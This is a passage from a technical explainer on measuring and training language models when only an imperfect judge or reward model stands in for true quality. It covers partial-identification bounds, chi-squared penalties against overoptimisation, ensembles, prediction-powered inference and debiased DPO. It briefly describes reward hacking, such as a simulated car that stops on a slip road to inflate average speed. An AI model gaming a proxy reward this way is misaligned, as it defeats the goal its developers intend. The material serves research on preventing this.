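Tracking features of the trained policy's responses also takes little effort, because a program or an AI judge can measure length, stated confidence and agreement without measuring V. However, the size of a change in these features does not reliably indicate the size of the damage. In the length-penalty experiment, stated confidence rose by 4 percentage points while accuracy on open questions fell by 15.

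A few well-chosen gold labels can help explain a warning. When measured violations rise suddenly, Dobi and colleagues check whether false positives caused it. They rerun the AI labeller on the same items and send the positives that most influence the estimate to experts. Labels chosen this way can show that a mistake caused the rise, but the developer still needs a random sample to estimate how common such mistakes are.

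## Bounding the gap when it cannot be measured

Developers can't always get gold labels for the responses that matter. An expert might need months to judge a research plan, or the policy might not exist yet. But they can still work out a range in which V must lie. Economists call this approach partial identification, and Charles Manski developed much of it. The researcher states an assumption about the errors and reports every value of V that fits both the assumption and the data, even if the range is wide.

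Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, apply this approach to AI judges that mark items as 1 or 0. They prove that without an assumption about the judges' accuracy, the true success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many judges agree. The judges might all be responding to something unrelated to correctness, such as a confident tone, in which case their verdicts would look the same whatever share of the answers was correct. Assuming that correct answers get at least as many votes as wrong ones doesn't help, because the votes could still be unrelated to correctness. However large the sample, a 95% confidence interval that is valid in all these cases would have to run from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

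### The disagreement bound

Suppose the developer can assume that S and V, both 1 or 0, disagree on at most a share d of answers. Each disagreement moves the count of successes by one, so

measured success − d ≤ true success ≤ measured success + d

In the earlier pass-or-fail example, the check passed 52% of policy A's answers and 57.5% of policy B's, and it gave the wrong result for 16% of A's answers and 27.5% of B's. A developer who knew only these figures could conclude that A's true success rate is between 36% and 68%, and B's between 30% and 85%. The true rate is at the low end of its range if every mistake is a wrong answer that passed, and at the high end if every mistake is a correct answer that failed.

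The ranges overlap, so B's higher score does not show that B is better. In fact, A succeeds on 60% of tasks and B on 50%. This bound alone would settle the ranking only if the two disagreement shares added up to less than the measured gap of 5.5 points.

### Narrowing the range

Further assumptions narrow the ranges:

| Assumption | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of at most 16% for A and 27.5% for B | 36–68% | 30–85% |
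| Same, and the check never fails a correct answer | 36–52% | 30–57.5% |
| Same, and the check never passes a wrong answer | 52–68% | 57.5–85% |
| No disagreement limit, but the check fails at most 20% of correct answers and passes at most 10% (A) or 35% (B) of wrong ones | 47–65% | 35–72% |

Assuming that errors go in only one direction halves each range. In this example they go in both directions, so the middle two assumptions are false. One gives a range that excludes A's true rate of 60%, and the other gives one that excludes B's true rate of 50%.

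The last row uses a formula from Chen and colleagues. If the false positive rate is at most f and the false negative rate is at most m,

(measured success − f) / (1 − f) ≤ true success ≤ measured success / (1 − m)

For A, at least 80% of correct answers pass, so a pass rate of 52% means that at most 65% of answers are correct. Likewise, at least 90% of wrong answers fail, so a failure rate of 48% means that at most 53% are wrong.

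The limits f and m have to come from gold labels or other outside evidence. Chen and colleagues advise using the cautious end of a confidence interval, estimated on data separate from the main sample. The limits also depend on the transport assumption. If the developer measured them on A's answers and applied them to B, B's range would be 53% to 72%, which excludes the true value.

Chen and colleagues place these bounds in a tradition that includes Horowitz and Manski's 1995 work on corrupted and contaminated data. In their sense, data are contaminated if errors occur independently of the true value. Suppose the check measures a pass rate of 52%, but random server failures replaced at most 16% of its verdicts and the rest are right. Then the other 84% of answers are representative of all answers, and between 36 and 52 of every 84 passed. The true rate is therefore between 43% and 62%, compared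 with 36% to 68% if the errors could depend on the true value.

An assumption can also determine which policy ranks higher without narrowing the range for either one. The earlier assumption of equal error rates for both policies does this, but here it would wrongly favour B because the check passes more of B's wrong answers than A's.

### Using several judges

With several judges, the developer can calculate a range from each and keep only the values that all the ranges share. Suppose a strict judge passes 52% of the answers and has A's limits from the table, so its range is 47% to 65%. A lenient judge passes 70%. It fails at most 5% of correct answers and passes at most 40% of wrong ones, so its range is 50% to 74%. The true rate must be between 50% and 65%. If the ranges had no value in common, at least one of the assumed limits would be wrong.

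Recording only the average vote loses some of this information. The judges pass 61% on average, and their average limits give a range of 48% to 70%. When Chen and colleagues used three named models to label toxic text, keeping each model's votes separate roughly halved the width of the range.

Agreement among judges can also put a lower bound on the true success rate, once someone has checked how often the answers they unanimously pass are correct. If gold labels show that at least 95% of those answers are correct, and the judges unanimously pass 40% of all answers, the true success rate is at least 38%.

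### A bound for correlated rewards

These bounds apply to a policy whose responses already have scores. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a bound on how much V changes as training moves the policy, assuming only that S and V have a known positive correlation r over the reference policy's behaviour.

First standardise both rewards by subtracting their averages under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations. A gain of 1 is then one standard deviation. Measure how far the policy has moved by

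χ² = average over the reference policy's responses of (π/π_ref − 1)²

A policy that keeps half of the reference policy's responses and doubles their probability has χ² = 1. One that keeps a fifth and makes them five times as likely has χ² = 4.

The proof considers the difference S − r × V. Under the reference policy it averages zero, and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r × r = 1 − r². When the policy changes, the average of this difference changes by

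average over the reference policy's responses of (π/π_ref − 1) × (S − r × V)

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Those average squares are χ² and 1 − r², so

gain in S − r × gain in V ≤ √((1 − r²) × χ²)

and therefore

gain in V ≥ (gain in S − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.6. A gain in S of 0.9 at χ² = 1 guarantees a gain in V of at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.375. A larger gain in S of 1.1 at χ² = 4 does not guarantee any improvement in V, because the lower bound is (1.1 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = −0.125.

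To use the bound in training, the developer maximises the average score minus a penalty of √(1 − r²) times the square root of χ², both in standardised units. This penalty is much stricter than the usual KL penalty on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the policy that produced one-in-a-billion responses 1% of the time had a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a χ² of about 100,000.

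For an agent that takes many steps, the bound compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Comparing only their choices within each situation isn't enough. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step led to very different blood glucose levels. For a chatbot that writes a single response to a prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

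### Testing the χ² penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings where they could calculate or approximate V. In the traffic simulation, for example, V was higher for shorter commutes and S was average speed. Without a penalty, the trained car stopped on a motorway slip road, which blocked the cars behind it and let the main traffic move faster.

The table gives the median V over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher values are better.

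| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on situations and choices | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |
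| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty made V worse than under the reference policy in every setting, and training with the χ² penalty made it better. For the chatbot, where a large reward model stood in for V, the χ² penalty had only a small advantage over the KL penalty. In the median run, GPT-4o-mini preferred the χ²-trained chatbot to the reference model in 52.8% of comparisons, and the KL-trained one in 51.5%. But the win rate was only 12% in one of the five KL runs, while it was at least 52% in every χ² run.

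These results show that the penalty can work, but not that a developer could set its strength without knowing V, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strengths by looking at V. In the four simulations, the best strengths for the kind of χ² penalty in the table were at most 0.2 in standardised units. The bound gives a strength that low only if r is at least 0.98.

Estimating χ² is also hard. The simulations estimated π/π_ref from the output of a classifier trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. For stability, the χ² estimate left out the top and bottom 1% of these ratios, which could hide the rare, large shifts that the bound is meant to penalise.

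### Why the correlation needs measuring

The correlation r is between S and V, so the developer can't estimate it from scores alone. Ludwig and colleagues' argument for a validation subsample therefore applies to both r and d. Bounds reduce the need for gold labels but rarely remove it. The developer can measure r before training by labeling the reference policy's responses, and doesn't need labels for the trained policy's responses.

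With 100 labelled responses and a measured r of 0.8, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. The guarantee is weaker when r is lower, so a cautious developer would use 0.72. The gain of 0.9 at χ² = 1 then guarantees 0.29 instead of 0.375.

Rare errors can make even this interval misleading. The earlier reward model with the rare 20-point bonus has a true correlation with V of 0.85, but 90% of 100-response samples would contain no errors and show a correlation of 1. For those samples, the bound would count the whole gain in S as a gain in V.

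### Training on a lower bound

A developer can train on a value that V is unlikely to fall below, instead of on its best estimate of V. The χ² penalty does this by deducting points from each response in proportion to π/π_ref. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a response that has become three times as likely loses 1.8 standardised points, and one that has become ten times as likely loses 6.

Another approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and lower an answer's score when they disagree about it. Suppose three reward models score one answer 5, 5 and 6, and another 9, 8 and 2. The second answer has the higher average, 6.3 against 5.3. If the developer uses the lowest score, or subtracts the standard deviation from the average, the first answer scores higher.

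Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, justify theoretically a simpler ensemble that averages the scores. They treat the reward models as independent draws from a training process. As the number n of models grows, the average V of the policy trained on their mean score approaches that of a policy trained on the training process's expected score, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward models' errors average out to zero for every response, that limit is the average V of a policy trained on V itself.

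A developer can't use the theorem to work out how many models are enough, because the gap also depends on a constant that can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest possible score. With M = 5 and β = 0.5, that is almost a billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments, but they cite earlier ones in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation.

### When the models share errors

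Averaging reward models can't remove an error they all make. If they all score flattery too high, the average is too high as well, and a penalty for disagreement doesn't help because their scores agree. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use their theorem to explain Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensembles keep the errors their members share. Developers often fine-tune all the reward models from the same base model, which makes shared errors more likely.

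In the earlier example of picking the best of 100 responses, the winner's average quality was 1.77 with one reward model, compared with 2.51 for a perfect one. Averaging the scores of five models with independent errors raises it to 2.29. If half of each model's error variance is shared with the others, five models reach only 1.98, and adding more cannot raise it above 2.05.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) also objects that averaging AI judges' scores or using juries of judges assumes that the judges are perfect or that their errors cancel out. Developers can make the judges' errors less alike by using different base models and training data, but they need gold labels to check whether this worked. The spread of an ensemble's scores is therefore a warning sign, not a bound on the error.

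### Worst-case rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, don't rely on reward models disagreeing. They consider every possible V that has correlation r with S, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst one. In standardised units, the worst case is

gain in V ≥ r × gain in S − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in S)²)

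V consists of a part that follows S and a part unrelated to it. The gain in S accounts for some of the policy's movement, and only the rest can make the unrelated part worse. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.9, the new formula raises the guarantee from 0.375 to 0.46. It gives a larger guarantee whenever the old formula guarantees an improvement, but both do so only when the gain in S exceeds √(1 − r²) times the square root of χ².

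In Liu, Sun and Zheng's experiments, the method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the actual V. In the chatbot setting, an ensemble improved V only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst case than the new method. But they chose r by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case result, which doesn't show that the actual V has this correlation with S. They acknowledge there is no principled way to choose r.

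### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The best-of-n example, where the correlation between S and V is 0.71, shows how cautious these bounds can be. The bounds use only the correlation and the distance moved, while the actual gain is known because the example specifies the errors.

| Responses sampled | Actual gain in V | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
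| 4 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1.25 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| 100 | 1.77 | −3.47 | −2.86 |

A developer who required a guaranteed improvement would stop at 12 samples, where the actual gain is about 1.15, and miss the rise to 1.77 at 100 samples. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any r below 1, there are cases where a policy could improve both S and V but their bound never guarantees an improvement.

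The bounds are wide because the correlation doesn't show where the errors lie, and they could be concentrated in the responses that training makes more common. Assuming normal, independent errors would reduce the bounds to a single value, but the scores and correlation aren't enough to check that assumption.

Liu, Sun and Zheng also tried restricting V to a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic simulation. This rules out implausible worst cases and shows which features the policy is most likely to neglect. Policies trained this way did best when the worst-case V used only those features. When V could also depend on features left out of training, their results declined, while policies trained without the restriction did almost as well as before.

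Even a wide range can support a decision if the whole range lies above or below the required level. A developer who will release a policy only if it succeeds on at least 30% of tasks can accept policy A, whose range starts at 36%. If the requirement were 50%, the developer would need better evidence.

Limits on a judge's error rates can also improve an estimate when a few gold labels are available. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's failure rate while restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This made the estimates less variable but introduced a small bias, and it helped most when gold labels were scarce.

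## Correcting estimates and training with a validation subsample

With gold labels for a random part of the responses that matter, a developer can estimate the stand-in's average error and subtract it:

corrected average of V = average of S over all cases − average of (S − V) over the validation subsample

In the pass-or-fail example, half of policy B's answers are correct, but 57.5% pass the check. Suppose the developer checks so many of B's answers that the 57.5% is practically exact, and experts mark a random 500 of them. On average, the check will have wrongly passed 17.5% of those 500 and wrongly failed 10%, which overstates B's accuracy by 7.5 points. Subtracting this error from 57.5% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

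This works no matter what the errors depend on, because a random subsample contains the same mix of errors as the rest of the data. It also doesn't need separate false positive and false negative rates, which the earlier correction for known error rates had to invert.

### When the judge's scores help

The developer could also ignore the check and use the 500 gold labels alone. The check is worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise, and with full correction it makes this one slightly less precise. The error has a variance of 0.269 per answer, compared with 0.25 for V, so an estimate of the average error from the 500 labeled answers is less precise than a direct estimate of the average V.

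| Estimate of B's success rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 500 gold labels alone | 2.24 |
| Check's pass rate, fully corrected | 2.32 |
| Check's scores with a weight of 0.46 | 1.99 |

The best estimate gives the check a weight λ between zero and one:

estimate = average V in the subsample + λ × (average S over all cases − average S in the subsample)

Setting λ = 1 applies the full correction, and setting λ = 0 uses the gold labels alone. The bracketed term averages zero, so any fixed λ gives the right answer on average. The estimate is most precise when λ is Cov(S, V) / Var(S), which is 0.1125 / 0.2444 = 0.46 for policy B. If the pass rate in the subsample is 2 points higher than across all of B's answers, the share of correct answers is probably about 0.9 points higher too, and the formula subtracts that excess.

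Survey statisticians have used both versions for decades. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the full correction is algebraically the same as the difference estimator, which Cassel and colleagues described in 1976. The weighted version corresponds to the generalised regression estimator, another survey method. Machine-learning researchers call the full correction prediction-powered inference (PPI) and the weighted version PPI++. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced PPI in 2023, and PPI++ followed. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the survey literature concentrates on averages and totals, while most PPI papers also cover regression coefficients and similar quantities.

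### Corrections in econometrics

In *Measurement Error Models with Auxiliary Data*, the economists Chen, Hong and Tamer (2005) developed a related method for data with measurement error. The errors can depend on the true values in any way. The method requires a second dataset that shows how V is distributed at each value of S, and it assumes that this distribution is the same in the main data. They applied it to the effect of schooling on earnings, using a 1978 survey matched to Social Security records.

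The second dataset doesn't have to be a simple random sample. Suppose the experts mark 250 of policy B's passes and 250 of its failures. About 70% of B's passes and 24% of its failures are correct, and the sample estimates both shares without bias. Weighting them by how often B passes and fails gives 0.575 × 0.696 + 0.425 × 0.235 = 50%. Subtracting the sample's unweighted average error, about 3.5 points, from 57.5% would wrongly give 54%.

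To correct a regression, the researcher regresses S on the features of interest in the large sample, regresses the error on the same features in the validation subsample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. In the earlier example of answer length, the score rises by 0.4 points per hundred words and the error by 0.3, so the corrected increase is 0.1 points. Ludwig and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign but correctly say in the text to subtract, since they define the error as the label minus the true value.

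They tested the correction on the congressional bills, repeatedly drawing 5,000 bills and revealing the human labels for 250 of them. Across the topics, models and prompts they tried, the corrected coefficients had almost no bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the right value about 95% of the time. The corrected coefficients also had a smaller average squared error than coefficients estimated from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 labels.

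The correction also limits a researcher's freedom to search for a convenient result. After correction, every prompt gives an estimate of the same quantity.

### How many gold labels a judge can save

With very many judged cases and the best λ, the number of gold labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between S and V. For policy B, r is 0.46 and r² is 0.21, so 396 gold labels with the check give about the same precision as 500 without it. Halving the number of gold labels would require a correlation of 0.71.

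Judges that strong may be rare for the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025 that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited judged cases (described in *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

For example, suppose a model gives correct answers 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The judge is most useful if it rejects all the wrong answers and an equal number of correct ones. In this best case r² is 0.44, so the developer still needs 56% as many gold labels as without the judge. If the judge's only mistakes are accepting wrong answers, it accepts every answer and doesn't reduce the number of gold labels needed.

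The judge has to be right about individual cases, not just on average. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, studied language models that simulate particular people from their earlier survey answers. In reconstructions of 12 behavioural studies, the simulated people could match average human results while revealing little about who differed from the average. They note that shuffling the simulated answers among people would leave the average unchanged but destroy any information about individuals. They also found that small samples of human answers often did not give a stable gain in precision.

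One reason is that the developer has to estimate λ from the same gold labels. In large samples, a tuned weight never makes the estimate less precise than gold labels alone, but Frankel and colleagues cite a proof that it can in small samples if the correlation between S and V is too low. When S and V follow a joint normal distribution, the correlation has to exceed about 0.24 for the tuned weight to improve precision with 20 gold labels, but only 0.04 with 500.

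Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, apply tuned weights to sites where people compare language models. In October 2026, the data on one such site, Arena, were so sparse that the true rank of its top-ranked model for mathematics could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th. These sites often choose which models to compare next based on earlier votes, so the votes aren't a simple random sample. Sargent and colleagues divide each vote's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair of models, and fit a separate weight for the judge on each pair. In synthetic experiments, their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

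### Correcting the training loss

The same subtraction can correct a training objective. Debiased DPO, the method of Xia and colleagues, starts from the ordinary DPO loss, which is low when the policy gives a high probability to the recorded choices. It has two parts:

corrected loss = average loss on AI-labelled pairs − average over human-labelled pairs of w × (loss with the AI's label − loss with the human's label)

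An AI judge also labels the human-labelled pairs, so each of these pairs has both losses. The weight w makes these pairs resemble the AI-labelled ones. It is the probability that the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs would write the two responses, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labelled pairs would write them.

In the second part of the formula, let d be the lead, in Bradley-Terry units, that the policy implicitly gives the response the AI judge preferred. If the human agrees with the judge, the two losses are equal and the pair adds nothing to the correction. If the human disagrees, the loss with the judge's label is lower by exactly d, so the correction adds w × d to the total loss. Training then pushes d down, which moves the policy away from the judge's choice.

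In the earlier example, a bias towards length cut the shorter answer's share of the labels from 73% to 43%, which put the longer answer ahead. With enough human-labelled pairs, the correction adds back the 30 percentage points, and the policy learns the shorter answer's true lead of 1 point.

With few human-labelled pairs, a flexible policy may overfit. The term w × d has no lower limit, so the policy could keep reducing the loss by memorising the pairs on which the judge and the human disagree. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that rewards are bounded and the set of possible policies isn't too complex.

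The theory also assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both datasets have the same distribution of prompts, and that any response in the AI-labelled data could also have appeared in the human-labelled data. Under these assumptions, the bound on the policy's loss in V has three terms. The first shrinks with more AI labels, and the second with more human labels. If the judge disagrees with people half as often, the second term stays the same with half as many human labels. The third comes from errors in w, so extra labels reduce it only if they improve the estimate of w.

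#### Results with deliberately biased judges

Xia and colleagues tested the method on writing positive film reviews, summarising posts and answering users. They gave each judge a bias. The judge for reviews favoured the response listed first when the scores were close, the judge for summaries favoured longer ones, and the judge for dialogue favoured text to which its own model assigned a high probability. The judges agreed with the target labels 63% to 67% of the time.

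Those target labels stood in for human labels but came from AI models, a sentiment classifier for the review task and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two. They covered 20% of the data. The model that supplied the target labels also judged the win rates in the table.

| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
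| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training, also preferred the corrected policies for summaries and dialogue, but by smaller margins. The 95% intervals for the dialogue results are ±1.9 points and don't account for variation between training runs. The main comparisons don't include training on the target labels alone, so they show that correcting the AI labels works better than mixing them in uncorrected, but not how much the AI labels added.

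For summaries, debiased DPO with target labels for 10% of the pairs won 73.4% of comparisons, slightly more than ordinary DPO with target labels for 30% (72.5%). The weights mattered less, since setting every w to 1 lowered the win rate only from 74.6% to 74.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Accepting some bias

An unbiased correction can be very noisy when gold labels are scarce. Frankel and colleagues' method, ABC-Align, accepts some of the judge's bias in return for less noise. At each training step it combines three gradients:

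gradient = a × G₁ + b × G₂ + (1 − a − b) × G₃

G₁ comes from the gold labels, G₂ from the judge's labels on a large batch without gold labels, and G₃ from the judge's labels on the same cases as G₁. If B is the difference between the judge's average gradient and the correct one, the combination has a bias of

(1 − a) × B

So the bias depends only on a, and b affects only the noise. Setting a = 1 gives the unbiased methods, with b as λ. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 means training on the judge's labels alone.

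With a = 1, the variance can't fall below R/n, however many cases the judge labels. Here n is the number of gold labels in the batch, and R is the part of the gold gradient's variance that the judge's gradient can't predict. With very many judged cases, the value of a that minimises the average squared error is

a = B² / (B² + R/n)

The formula trusts the judge more when its bias is small or gold labels are few. It also works for estimating an average. For policy B, the bias is 7.5 points and R is 0.198, which gives these typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points):

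| Gold labels | Check alone | Best unbiased estimate | Best a | Estimate with best a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 0.36 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 0.59 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0.93 | 1.9 |

Allowing bias helps a lot with 50 gold labels and hardly at all with 500. But the table assumes the developer knows the bias. An estimate of it from 50 gold labels has a standard error of 7.3 points, about as large as the bias itself. Frankel and colleagues therefore adjust a and b gradually during training, using results from many batches. They prove that over a long run this does nearly as well as the best fixed pair of values.

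The remaining bias can matter more in training than in a single estimate, because noise partly cancels from step to step and bias doesn't. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that gradually removes it.

#### Results for reward models, DPO and GRPO

Frankel and colleagues mostly simulated the judge by flipping correct labels at random. In the hardest reward-model test, they flipped 20% of the labels and kept gold labels for 1% of the pairs. Accuracy on new pairs was 77% with ABC-Align, 70% with an unbiased correction and 64% with gold labels alone. Random flips only shrink the margins by which a reward favors one response over another, so tolerating some of the judge's bias does little harm in such a test.

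They also trained reward models with labels from other reward models, which make systematic mistakes such as favoring long answers. The table rows for these experiments and for DPO use gold labels for 5% of the pairs. In the DPO row, 10% of the judge's labels were flipped at random. The figures are accuracy on new pairs.

| Source of the other labels | Gold labels only | All labels, uncorrected | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
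|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 82% agreement with people | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Reward model, 74% agreement | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| Reward model, 66% agreement | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer, 50% agreement | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |
| Random flips, DPO | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, but its advantage can't come entirely from the judge's information. It beat gold labels alone by 5 points even with a source that agreed with people no more often than chance, and it did better with the judge at 74% agreement than with the one at 82%. Some of the gain may come from steadier training steps. These tests measure accuracy on a fixed dataset, not the quality of a trained policy's responses.

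The GRPO experiment measured the trained policy itself, on school mathematics. A program checked the answers to some questions, and a noisier reward model scored the rest. The policy solved 72.1% of new problems when the program checked 5% of the questions, and 75.2% when it checked 30%. An unbiased correction did 1.5 to 2 percentage points worse. The program could check answers immediately, so the gold labels at every training step came from the current policy's own answers.

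### When the correction comes from an older policy

Human gold labels are usually collected before training, and correcting a later estimate with them can make it worse. Suppose policy A is a model before training and policy B is the same model afterwards. A's measured success rate is 52% and its true rate is 60%, so the check scores A 8 points too low. B's measured rate is 57.5% and its true rate is 50%, so the check scores B 7.5 points too high. A developer who corrected B's measured rate with A's average error would add 8 points and report 65.5%, which is 15.5 points too high.

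Chen, Hong and Tamer's method also fails here. About 92% of A's passes are correct, compared with 70% of B's, and applying A's shares to B gives an estimate of 64%.

A correction can stop working because the grader has changed and now scores the same response differently, or because the policy now writes different responses. These two problems need different remedies.

#### If the grader has changed

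Many health surveys ask people for their height and weight without measuring them. The standard correction takes a survey that both asked and measured, predicts measured weight from reported weight, and applies the prediction to the main survey. It assumes that people who report a given weight have the same average true weight in both surveys. But in *Adjusting Body Mass for Measurement Error with Invalid Validation Data*, Courtemanche, Pinkston and Stewart (2014) found that misreporting in three nationally representative datasets appeared to depend on the context of the survey.

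They therefore match people by rank. Suppose everyone understates their weight by 2 kg in the survey with measurements and by 5 kg in the main survey. Someone who weighs 92 kg reports 87 kg in the main survey, and the standard correction raises this only to 89 kg. The rank correction finds the person's percentile among the main survey's reported weights, say the 80th, and assigns the measured weight at the same percentile in the survey with measurements, which is 92 kg.

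The rank correction requires only that people who report higher weights are heavier on average in both surveys, and that both surveys represent the same population. In the study's data, differences in misreporting affected the standard correction but not the rank correction.

A developer could use ranks in the same way if a new version of an AI judge scores everything a point higher. But ranks could not measure the effect of training, because the old and new policies are different populations. The method would assign the new policy's median response the same quality as the old policy's median response, so every policy would look equally good.

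#### If the responses have changed

A fixed reward model's error on a given response stays the same, so a developer can reuse old gold labels for a new policy. Each label gets the weight π/π_ref, so a response counts for more if the new policy writes it more often than the old one did. This works only if the old sample contains the kinds of response that the new policy writes. Wang and colleagues similarly note that applying a correction to a new group of people requires overlap between the groups and a stable pattern of errors.

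Even when the old and new policies overlap, a few responses can receive most of the total weight. A common approximation is that n labels from the old policy are as informative as n / (1 + χ²) labels from the new one, where χ² is the earlier measure of how far the policy has moved. Picking the best of 100 responses gives 1 + χ² of about 50, so 500 old labels are about as informative as ten new ones.

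Long responses make this worse because a response's weight is the product of the weights of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. If each token independently contributed a χ² of only 0.05, a response of 200 tokens would have 1 + χ² = 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. For preference labels, the developer has to multiply the weights of the two responses being compared.

In practice, researchers limit the weights, which brings back some of the bias. Xia and colleagues' other method, DIPO, estimates how often people would prefer the current policy's responses to the reference policy's, and updates the weights as the policy changes. Its theory assumes unlimited weights, but the method keeps each weight between 0.8 and 1.25, so a pair that has become ten times as likely counts as only 1.25 pairs. Widening the range to 0.7–1.43 lowered the win rate for summaries from 69.8%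 to 68.8%.

### Retraining the reward model during training

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such weights to correct the reward model itself. After training the policy for a while, the method retrains the reward model on the original human comparisons. It weights each comparison by the probability that the current policy would write both responses, divided by the probability that the original policy would. Policy training then resumes with the new reward model, and the cycle can repeat without new labels.

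Reweighting can help because a reward model is usually too simple to be accurate everywhere. The unweighted version is fitted to the responses that the original policy wrote, so it may be less accurate on the rarer ones that the current policy favours. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough data and bounded weights, the reweighted model approaches the best fit it can achieve on the current policy's responses. If the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly, unlimited data would make both the weighted and unweighted versions correct on the responses the data covered.

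In tests on summaries with a larger reward model as V, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training. The method raised this to 71.4% with one retrained reward model and 73.6% with two. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Most of the improvement may not have come from the weights. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a million times as likely then gets at most about 1.4% more weight. Their method also changes the KL penalty, so that it measures movement from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, the results were:

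| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| New KL reference only | 67.5% |
| New KL reference and one retrained reward model | 68.6% |
| New KL reference and two retrained reward models | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference produced about two-thirds of the total gain. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty did not match the full method, so the moving reference and the retraining together do more than let the policy move further from its starting point.

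### Fresh gold labels

Collecting gold labels on the current policy's responses avoids the overlap problem. Ackermann and colleagues chose reweighting because new human comparisons are slow and expensive, but a small fresh sample can be more useful than a large old one. With 100 random gold labels on B's answers and the best weight for the check, the standard error is 4.5 points. The correction from A's labels was off by 15.5 points, and more labels on A's answers would not reduce that error.

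The developer has to keep drawing some of the fresh cases at random. Sargent and colleagues prove this for rankings of language models. With a better judge, fewer randomly sampled human comparisons are needed, but an imperfect judge never removes the need for them. During training, a developer could pause at intervals, label a random sample of the current policy's responses, and re-estimate the correction before continuing. The interval should depend on how quickly the policy is changing.

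## Measuring without a gold standard

All these corrections treat the gold label as the true value of V. Ludwig and colleagues assume that some way of measuring V would satisfy the researcher if it could be scaled up. This assumption holds for some of the things developers want from a model, but not all.

### Three tests of the definition

A factual answer passes easily because someone with enough time can look it up, as with the capital of a country, and a second person will find the same answer. People still make mistakes, as in the faulty database queries described earlier, but others can find and fix them.

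A long research report is harder to grade. In *Exposía* (2026), pairs of instructors graded students' research proposals and peer reviews, spending one to two hours on each proposal. Their scores were usually close but correlated at only 0.27, so the instructors often disagreed about which work was better.

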